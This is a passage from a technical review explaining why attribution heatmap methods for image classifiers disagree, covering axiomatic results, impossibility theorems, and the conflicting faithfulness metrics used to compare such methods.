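Here Δ(S) is the interaction of the features in the set S, and w_S is the difference between the shares of that interaction that the two methods give each feature in S. For pixel 1 of the three-pixel image, Shapley values assign half of the −0.4 interaction and occlusion assigns all of it. The difference is (0.5 − 1) × (−0.4) = 0.2, which matches the difference between the two attributions, 0.6 − 0.4. If two methods handle interactions identically but one samples marginally and the other conditionally, they disagree only because of dependence between features.

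Herbinger and colleagues use these results to find groups of inputs for which explanations agree. In one of their examples, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ averages to zero because the two cases cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Splitting the data by x₂ makes both effects equal to 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. GRANITE searches for such splits with a decision tree.

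On hourly bicycle rental data, three levels of tree splits left 3 to 4 per cent of the original disagreement between pure and full effects for individual predictions, depending on the model. Between marginal and conditional sampling, 11 to 16 per cent of the disagreement remained. These are large reductions, but each attribution now describes a feature's effect within a subgroup, which is partly a different quantity from the one measured before the splits.

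The theorem about interactions also holds for images, as the three-pixel calculation shows, but the splitting procedure is hard to apply to them. Herbinger and colleagues applied it only to tables and suggest using concepts instead of pixels to extend it to vision models. Unlike "working days", a group such as "images in which pixel 3,127 is brighter than 0.4" usually has no meaning. The computation needed for the search also grows with the square of the number of features.

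GRANITE fully explains disagreement only among the methods it covers, because Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as a difference in masking or interaction. A gradient doesn't mask any pixels, and it can disagree with occlusion even when there is only one pixel and so no interaction. If that pixel is saturated and the score is min(1, 2x), gradient times input gives 0 and occlusion gives 1. Saturation therefore needs to stay on the list of causes for image classifiers, alongside masking and interaction. GRANITE's three options for handling interactions also leave out Integrated Gradients, because it divides an interaction unequally, though the weights of Deng and colleagues include it.

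### Backward rules that lose the class

Han and colleagues leave several popular methods out of the linear-fit framework, including relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. One reason is that methods with their own backward rules depend on a network's architecture, so they cannot be fits to only the function the network computes. Guided backpropagation, for example, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Basic relevance propagation is a partial exception, because on ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, which is in the framework.

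Rules that pass back only positive contributions have a more serious problem. The positive-only version of relevance propagation is

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+}\, R_k ,$$

where (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that repeating such a step through many layers gradually erases where the relevance started.

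Suppose a network has two units, A and B, in every layer, and the rule for passing relevance down a layer sends 80 per cent of A's relevance to the A below and 20 per cent to the B below, while B sends 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to B. One layer down, relevance that started entirely at A is split (0.8, 0.2) between A and B, and relevance that started entirely at B is split (0.3, 0.7). After five layers the two splits are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.58, 0.42), and after ten layers both round to (0.60, 0.40). If A and B in the top layer stand for "cat" and "dog", the heatmaps for the two classes are then practically the same.

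Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the heatmap for display then removes the differences in scale. Negative entries would let contributions cancel, which would keep the results for different starting vectors distinct.

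The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues tested two real convolutional networks that were standard at the time, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 ImageNet photographs. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through the networks and measured how closely each pair aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction. Alignment reached at least 0.99 for all the modified backward rules except DeepLIFT and basic relevance propagation. The alpha-beta rule converged even in the common setting that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1, so including some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence.

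The heatmaps showed the loss of class information. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, positive-only relevance propagation gave VGG-16 almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across the test photographs, the converging methods produced heatmaps for the correct class and a random class that had a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The converging methods lose information from the later layers in the same way, although those layers determine the final prediction.

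A further experiment supports this explanation. DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but it lets each feed into the other in the layers below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged as well.

Guided backpropagation loses the same information in a slightly different way. Setting values to zero during the backward pass makes that pass nonlinear, so the theorem about matrix products does not apply. Sixt and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis which found that the method tends to reconstruct the image instead of explaining the decision. This would explain why it produces sharp outlines of objects.

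Mixing the rules only partly solves the problem. A common recipe uses basic relevance propagation in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, whole regions of the resulting heatmaps could become stronger or weaker depending on the class, but the fine detail within them hardly changed. On ResNet-50, the recipe did not prevent the convergence.

Such heatmaps can look convincing on a photograph with one object because the object's outline is a plausible explanation for its class. But they are misleading when the user wants to know why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog". Agreement with another method on single-object photographs is therefore weak evidence for these heatmaps, and a test on images with two classes is more informative. Sixt and colleagues add that the problem may matter less in some medical uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's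 disease, where local detail is predictive and the image contains no competing object.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that modified backpropagation methods often give nearly identical heatmaps after large changes to a network's weights, but considers existing theories incomplete because they cannot predict new behaviour. It proposes that the heatmaps show which input information enters a decision, rather than scoring the inputs. If so, these methods and contribution methods produce different kinds of output, and we should expect some disagreement between them even when both work as intended.

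### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM differs from pixel methods partly because its grid is coarse. In ResNet-50, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation fills in the values between the cell centres.

Interpolation makes a Grad-CAM heatmap smooth whatever the classifier responds to. If a whisker two pixels wide determined the prediction, a gradient heatmap could show a thin line, but linear interpolation would spread even one positive cell of the Grad-CAM grid into a blob up to 64 pixels across. The pixels' order within the blob depends on their distance from the centre of the cell, not on any evidence about them. A rank correlation over all pixels still counts this order as part of the explanation.

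The highlighted location is also approximate. By the last layer, each cell has combined information from a wide area of the photograph, so the pixels that produced a pattern may extend well beyond the highlighted cell where the network stores it.

Averaging the gradient over the grid can also cause disagreement. Suppose one feature map has the value 1 in two cells, and the gradient of the target score is 0.6 in one and −0.4 in the other. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1 and gives both cells 0.1, although the pattern in the second cell lowers the score. HiResCAM, a variant that Sarpong and Commey say corrects this fault, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 0.6 and −0.4.

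Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, while HiResCAM uses the gradient at each cell. The averaging makes no difference in networks such as ResNet-50, where the last feature maps pass through a global average and then a linear layer, because every cell of a map has the same gradient. In VGG-16, dense layers follow the last feature maps, so the gradient can vary from cell to cell. The two methods can therefore agree on one classifier and disagree on another, even when both classifiers make the same prediction.

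## Can theory say which method is right?

Theory can show that a method is unsuitable for a particular question, but it has not produced one method that is right for every question. Some researchers list properties that attributions should have and prove that only one method has all of them. Others prove limits on what a heatmap can reveal about a classifier.

### Six axioms

Researchers call the desirable properties axioms. This table lists the six used in most of the arguments, with an example of a method that violates each one.

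| Axiom | Requirement | A method that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the target score minus its value at the baseline | Occlusion, which gave a sum of 0.9 instead of 1.3 on the three-pixel image |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions | The absolute value of the gradient |
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and their scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | The gradient at a saturated pixel |
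| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | RISE, which would give such a pixel 0.75 on the three-pixel image |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions | A path method that brightens pixel 1 fully before pixel 2 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Relevance propagation |

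Exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all six, apart from technical exceptions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives one. Integrated Gradients is undefined for the function max(x₁, x₂) with the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, because the derivatives do not exist anywhere along the path between them.

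Failing an axiom is a reason to reject a method only if the user needs the property that the axiom describes, so the table alone does not rule out the gradient, occlusion or relevance propagation. Someone who wants to know how far the score would fall if a sticker covered one part of a road sign needs the occlusion value for that part, even though the values for all the parts do not add up as the axiom requires.

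### Unique, but only for a given set-up

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payoff among players satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. The proof, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out, breaks every game into simple ones called unanimity games, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of a particular set of players is present and 0 otherwise.

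For the three-pixel image with a black baseline, the game is a weighted sum of four unanimity games. The weights are the pixels' separate effects (0.8, 0.6 and 0.3) and the interaction of −0.4 between pixels 1 and 2. In each unanimity game, pixels outside the game's set get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and pixels inside it share the payoff equally, by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, each pixel's attribution is the weighted sum of its shares, so the only possible attributions are (0.6, 0.4, 0.3).

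This argument starts from a value function, which scores every set of visible pixels, but the axioms do not determine what replaces the hidden pixels. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls the choice of value function the critical question. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that different set-ups give such different results that the uniqueness proof becomes meaningless as a reason to trust any one of them.

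In the earlier example of two identical pixels, the classifier used only pixel 1, yet Shapley values with conditional sampling gave both pixels 0.15. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, not the classifier. Pixel 2 is not a dummy in the conditional game, because revealing it changes the expected score.

The uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients also had a gap. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, and that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method. They based the first claim on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that a classifier's score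 can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so the theorem does not carry over. Methods that use paths on which a pixel brightens, darkens and brightens again also satisfy the four axioms, although the original theorem excludes them.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired this step with another axiom. If the score never falls along any direct path from the baseline to the image, meaning a path on which each pixel moves only towards its final value, no pixel may receive a negative attribution. The methods that remain are averages over direct paths. Integrated Gradients uses one direct path, the straight line. Shapley values average over d! direct paths, one for each order of switching on the d pixels individually, which makes six for the three-pixel image.

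Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore both satisfy the repaired axioms, even with symmetry added. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Shapley values met their conditions, but set the method aside because it takes too long to compute. That is a good practical reason to use Integrated Gradients, but it does not make its attributions more correct.

One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's later proofs separates Integrated Gradients from Shapley values using an axiom called proportionality. If the score depends only on the sum of the pixel values and the baseline is black, the axiom requires each pixel's attribution to be proportional to its value. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with pixel values 0.8 and 0.6, Integrated Gradients gives 0.571 and 0.429, which have the required ratio of 4 to 3. Shapley values give 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 3 to 2. But accepting the axiom means deciding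 that credit should follow brightness rather than the average over the orders in which pixels are added, and that is what the methods disagree about in the first place.

Sarpong and Commey suggest that which of two conflicting heatmaps is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. This describes the choice between the gradient and Integrated Gradients well. But preferring certain axioms doesn't help one choose between a black and a white baseline, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the same axioms with both and still gives different heatmaps.

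### No method fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues, who describe eight attribution methods as linear fits over different neighbourhoods, proved a "no free lunch" theorem about such fits. Let ℓ measure the error of a simple formula g at an input x, and let 𝒢 be the set of allowed formulas, such as all linear ones. The smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve is

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x) .$$

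The theorem is that however well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, 𝒢).

In the proof, the new neighbourhood consists of the points on a straight line from the image being explained to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's largest error in this neighbourhood is therefore its largest error anywhere, which cannot be smaller than the largest error of the best formula.

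For example, the saturated pixel from the previous section has a value of 0.8, and the score is min(1, 2x). The gradient corresponds to a constant score of 1, which is exact for every value from 0.5 upwards but wrong by 1 at black. The line 2x is exact up to 0.5 but wrong by 1 at white. The line x + 0.25 has the smallest maximum error of any straight line, 0.25.

The theorem needs very few assumptions, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may include images that no user cares about, and for a linear classifier d(f, 𝒢) is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out. Still, it shows that no heatmap can be called best until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

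Han and colleagues saw this pattern in a small network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting small changes as success. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise.

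Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a rule called model recovery. If the classifier is itself a formula of the type the method fits, the method should be able to return that formula exactly. On a linear model with continuous inputs, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so, because the other five methods multiply each weight by the input. They therefore recommend these three for continuous data, which would include pixel brightness. They also accept versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that omit this multiplication.

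They also object that methods that switch features on and off can miss everything the score does between those two states. For example, suppose the score is sin(2πx), where x is the pixel's value, and x is 0.5. The score is 0 both there and at black (x = 0), so occlusion gives the pixel no importance, although the gradient at 0.5 is about −6.3.

Model recovery is a reasonable check, but it doesn't settle the disagreement on images. Pixel 3 of the three-pixel image has a weight of 0.6 and contributes 0.3, and both numbers describe the classifier exactly. Preferring the weight means choosing to measure the effect of a small change to the pixel rather than how much the pixel added. Han and colleagues themselves attribute the failure of Integrated Gradients to the way the fit expresses its formula, not to the quality of the fit. The check also tests methods only on models simple enough to recover,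 so the gradient passes on every linear model even though it gives zero to a saturated pixel.

### Complete methods can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can work out from an attribution how the classifier behaves close to the image. They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that brightening a pixel slightly raises the score, and the alternative that it lowers the score. The user sees the attributions φ(f) and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ(f)), where h is any decision rule. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

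$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)) .$$

Here 𝓕₀ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and 𝓕₁ contains those for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the lowest probability, across the models in 𝓕₀, of correctly keeping the null hypothesis. Sensitivity (the statistical measure, not the axiom) is the lowest probability, across the models in 𝓕₁, of correctly rejecting it. A user who ignores the heatmap and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both. The two add up to 1 for any guess that ignores the heatmap, and to 2 for a perfect rule.

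Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the total is at most 1 for every complete and linear method. Their linearity axiom is mild, requiring only that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

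Four models, each taking a single pixel as input, illustrate the proof. The pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is black, and the user wants to know how the score behaves between 0.7 and 0.9. Each model's score is linear between the values in the table.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Complete attribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
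| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

With one pixel, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. The attribution is 1 for models A, B and C, although brightening the pixel raises the score of A, lowers that of B and leaves that of C unchanged. It is 0 for model D, even though D behaves exactly like A near the image. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and an attribution of 0 doesn't show that the pixel has no effect.

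The theorem follows from models A and B. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability p after seeing an attribution of 1, model A limits specificity to 1 − p and model B limits sensitivity to p, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The argument extends to a whole image when functions of the other pixels are added to the score, because linearity keeps the first pixel's attribution at 1.

### Agreement between methods is no protection

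In this theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues compare the attributions one method gives for two different models, not the attributions two methods give for one model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attribution methods must disagree, though some readers have taken it that way. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement mathematically unavoidable.

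Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any chosen number, there is a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that same number. On model B, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 1, which would mislead a user who took it to mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score. Occlusion, which is not complete in general, also gives 1 here. Agreement among these three methods is therefore weak evidence of how a small change to a pixel would affect the score.

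*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a newer result with a similar name, also concerns a different problem. It gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being many equally good models that use the correlated features differently. It therefore concerns rankings that should hold across those models, not conflicting heatmaps for a single trained classifier.

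### Gradients have a limit too

The gradient separates models A, B and C correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it gives perfect specificity and sensitivity when the range of changes is small enough, but how small depends on the network. For any range chosen in advance, a rich set of models includes one whose gradient is zero at the image but whose score still changes sharply within that range.

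Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this weakness into a general result. They start with a set of functions that the classifier could be, and keep only those that give the correct score for the input. They then ask whether the explanation narrows this set further in a meaningful way. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is high if the functions in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at randomly drawn data points. An explanation is informative if

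$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}) ,$$

where 𝓕_predict contains the functions with the right score, 𝓕_explain contains those that also have the same explanation, and n is the number of data points.

Gradients are not informative about the set of all differentiable functions with scores between −1 and 1. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take the function that best matches the random labels and change it in a tiny region around the input so that it has the required gradient there. The region contains none of the data points, so the function still matches the labels equally well. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out some functions, but the remaining ones can match random labels as well as the full set can.

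Even a function that is almost a straight line can cause this problem. The function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point correctly describes the wiggle but gives the user no information about the overall trend.

Günther and colleagues also proved that Shapley-based explanations are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these explanations depend on much more than the input's immediate surroundings. Each Shapley value depends on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can match random labels in small regions that contain no such inputs, while its scores elsewhere produce the required Shapley values.

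The definition is strict enough that an exact decomposition can count as uninformative. The same negative result holds for sums of single-feature trees, even though Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly for these models. The definition is also lenient in that any reduction in complexity, however small, makes an explanation informative, even if the explanation isn't useful.

### Are trained networks better behaved?

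These proofs cover every model in a large set, including models that no training process would produce. Specificity and sensitivity are measured in the worst case, so a decision rule that works for most real classifiers can score poorly because of a single contrived model. Statisticians judge ordinary hypothesis tests by the same standard, but usually for much narrower families of models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may give networks structure that makes attributions more reliable than their theorem suggests.

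The analysis also covers average cases, including the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and n is at least 2. At x = 1, with baselines that average zero but often lie far from it, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for at least 28.6 per cent of the functions. For example, when a = 1, n = 2 and the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.81. Simple functions can therefore produce these errors too, though these functions are not image classifiers either.

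For a more realistic test, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Average accuracy was 99, 90 and 80 per cent respectively. They took 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, and varied one pixel at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether the pixel's attribution predicted the direction of the change in the output, and whether attributions identified the pixels with an unusually large effect.

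SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME performed close to random guessing on all three collections. On five tabular datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were again mostly close to guessing, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

The image results are evidence against reading heatmaps pixel by pixel, but only weak evidence for the theorem. The gradient is not a complete method and should predict the effect of small changes well, yet it did no better than the others, so something besides completeness must have made the task hard. One possible reason is that a single pixel barely affects the output. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same. LIME also estimated the effects of at least 784 pixels from only 100 noisy copies, and the SHAP program hid groups of pixels instead of single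 ones. The experiment did not test whether heatmaps predict the effect of changing a whole region, which is closer to how people use them.

Gradient methods benefit if trained networks are smoother than the proofs assume. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative when there are fixed limits on both their size and how fast they change. A developer can instead state how much the gradient varies within a given distance of the input, which makes the explanation informative for any differentiable function with bounded gradients. Ordinary image classifiers may not be smooth enough, since Smilkov and colleagues found large changes in the gradient between images that people cannot tell apart. Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data, but they note that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their input often have more readable gradients, which fits their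 theory.

Smoothness is much less help to complete methods. The slopes of models A and B never exceed 1.6 in size, so a limit on steepness would not exclude either model, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under such a limit. A complete method would be reliable for small changes if the score changed at a nearly constant rate from the baseline to the image, but a saturated classifier's score does not.

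Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to choose a baseline inside the range that matters, which violates the theorem's assumption about the baseline. With a baseline of 0.7 instead of black, any complete method gives 0.1 for model A, −0.1 for model B and 0 for model C, which correctly describes what darkening the pixel to 0.7 would do. With a single pixel, this is the same as running the classifier at 0.7 and comparing the scores.

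## Can faithfulness scores pick the better heatmap?

Theory doesn't settle which of two heatmaps is better, so many researchers test them by experiment. They alter the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, run the classifier again, and compute a faithfulness score from the change in its output. The score can show which heatmap better predicts the effect of one particular alteration, but not which is better in general. A different alteration often favors a different heatmap, and this happens even with three pixels.

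### Deletion and insertion

To compute a deletion score, a program replaces the highest-ranked pixel with a fill value, such as black, and records the target score. It then replaces the second-ranked pixel as well, then the third, and averages the recorded scores:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}\big) .$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image without its k highest-ranked pixels, and L is the number of steps. A lower value is better, because the target score should fall quickly if the heatmap ranks the most important pixels highest. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the fill value and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first, so a higher value is better.

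Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels of the three-pixel image in the order 1, 2, 3, and occlusion ranks them 1, 3, 2. The table shows the target scores with a black fill. It leaves out the last step, which is the same for both rankings.

| Ranking | Deletion, after 1 and 2 pixels | Sum | Insertion, after 1 and 2 pixels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients: 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.8 |
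| Occlusion: 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8, 1.1 | 1.9 |

Integrated Gradients scores better on deletion and occlusion scores better on insertion, and neither result is due to a poor ranking. Of the six possible orders, 1, 2, 3 has the lowest deletion sum and 1, 3, 2 has the highest insertion sum, so no ranking for this image can be best on both tests.

The conflict comes from the redundancy between pixels 1 and 2. Once pixel 1 is black, blacking out pixel 2 lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 0.3 for pixel 3, so pixel 2 is the better one to delete second. But once pixel 1 is visible, revealing pixel 2 adds only 0.2, compared with 0.3 for pixel 3, so pixel 3 is the better one to insert second.

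Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that inserting the k most important pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others. A full insertion run therefore produces the same images as a deletion run that starts with the least important pixel. Deletion mostly tests the highest-ranked pixels, while insertion also depends on whether the classifier can do without the lowest-ranked ones.

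### Correlation, retraining and imputation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Faithfulness correlation also uses the sizes of the attributions. As Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, describe it, a program picks sets of features, replaces each set with the fill value, and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the set's attributions:

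$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_S \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i ,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \Big) .$$

The image x∖S is the original with the features in S replaced. On the three-pixel image, which method scores higher depends on how many pixels S contains. With one pixel at a time, occlusion scores a perfect 1 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.53. With two pixels at a time, Integrated Gradients scores 0.99 and occlusion scores 0.40. Blacking out pixels 1 and 2 lowers the classifier's score by 1.0, more than blacking out any other pair, but their occlusion attributions add up to 0.6, less than the 0.7 for pixels 1 and 3.

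Replacing pixels can produce an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the classifier's output may then change because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is meant to avoid this by training a classifier on images that contain the fill value. As described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), a researcher computes a heatmap for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each, and trains a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If accuracy drops sharply, the heatmaps had identified important pixels.

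But the new network can learn to use other evidence. In the earlier example of two identical pixels, the classifier used only pixel 1. If a researcher removed pixel 1 from every training image, the new network could read the same value from pixel 2 and lose no accuracy, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted pixel 1 would look wrong. Gevaert and colleagues add that the shape and position of the removed region can also reveal the class. They conclude that ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels a given model uses. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show which of two conflicting heatmaps for one photograph is better.

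Removal with imputation, or ROAD, keeps the original classifier and changes what replaces the removed pixels. Klein and colleagues describe it as replacing the highest-ranked pixels with linear estimates plus some noise, then measuring how accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced. The estimates come from the surrounding pixels, so the altered image has fewer sharp edges than one with blacked-out pixels. But a good estimate can restore the information that the test was supposed to remove. If pixel 2 always equals pixel 1, estimating pixel 1 from pixel 2 restores it exactly, so removing pixel 1 has no measured effect. The noise also needs tuning. Klein and colleagues warn that with the wrong amount, the classifier gets either every altered version of an image right or every one wrong.

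### How often the scores conflict

Tomsett and colleagues compared several faithfulness scores on a convolutional network that classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with 86 per cent accuracy. They scored heatmaps from the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation that gives only positive values. As a control, they added an edge detector, which does not use the network.

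When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the best-scoring method depended on what replaced them. Gradient times input did best with the dataset mean, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. If a heatmap is good, deleting its lowest-ranked pixels first should leave the classifier's score for the target class nearly unchanged. On this second test, the order of the methods reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

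Tomsett and colleagues give a plausible reason for the edge detector's success. The detector ranks flat areas lowest, and painting part of a plain sky with the mean colour removes little that helps identify the object. A heatmap can therefore score well on this test without containing any information about the classifier.

They also measured how consistently each score ranked the methods from one photograph to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

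$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} .$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

When alpha is low, the method with the best average score is a poor guide to which of two conflicting heatmaps is better for a particular photograph. A low alpha does not prove that the score is faulty, because one method may work better on frogs and another on ships. The experiment covered a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as an estimate of how often it does.

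In the journal version of their paper, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) extended this work to eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Most scores again had a low alpha, though they were more consistent on the two simplest collections. Correlations between different scores were mostly weak. On the larger images, methods with coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP, did well on some scores, while methods with fine-grained heatmaps, such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, did well on others.

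In an ImageNet example from the 2022 version, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the scores that Gevaert and colleagues selected, but lost clearly on two. One deletes whole superpixels, and the other counts how many pixel deletions it takes to change the predicted class.

Changing the fill can change the order of the methods even when scores with different fills are correlated across images. In Tomsett and colleagues' data, deletion scores with the two fills had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 across images, yet the winning method changed. Gevaert and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their deletion scores on ImageNet with a mean-colour fill had correlations of 0.87 with scores from a blurred fill and 0.85 with scores from a random fill. But these correlations were also calculated across images for one method at a time. They show that if a method's heatmap for a photograph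 scores well with one fill, it usually scores well with another, which does not rule out a change in the order of the methods.

Stassin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by averaging each method's scores over 2,000 images and correlating the averages. No pair of faithfulness scores correlated significantly on every network and dataset. The closest pair on ImageNet was faithfulness correlation and a variant that compares each feature's attribution with the drop in the network's output when that feature is removed. Their Kendall correlations were 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16. The study included only nine attribution methods and three dummy heatmaps, so a moderate correlation could easily have failed to reach significance.

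### LATEC

LATEC, a 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is much larger, with 17 methods, 20 scores and about 327,000 heatmaps for photographs, retinal scans, satellite images and three-dimensional data. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from different scores varied less than random ranks would. For occlusion and three other methods, the ranks varied significantly less in only about 27 per cent of cases. The significance threshold was 0.1, so about 10 per cent of cases would pass by chance.

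That 27 per cent is an average over scores for faithfulness, for stability under small changes to the image, and for simplicity. The faithfulness scores alone can agree even less, and for occlusion they never agreed significantly better than random ranks. One attention-based method for transformers ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness scores, including ROAD, and 16th or 17th on three others.

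For KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases. For KernelSHAP, the agreement was mostly on a poor rating, which its settings could explain. Klein and colleagues divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a standard 224 by 224 image, and ran KernelSHAP with only 10 masked copies. No regression can estimate 196 effects well from 10 results. Agreement between scores is therefore evidence about how well a method worked with the settings used, which may not be its best.

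Klein and colleagues also found that ROAD rankings correlated negatively with rankings from the deletion-type scores whose weakness ROAD was meant to fix. So a better fill can reverse the result rather than just make the same measurement more precise.

### Strange images and fill values

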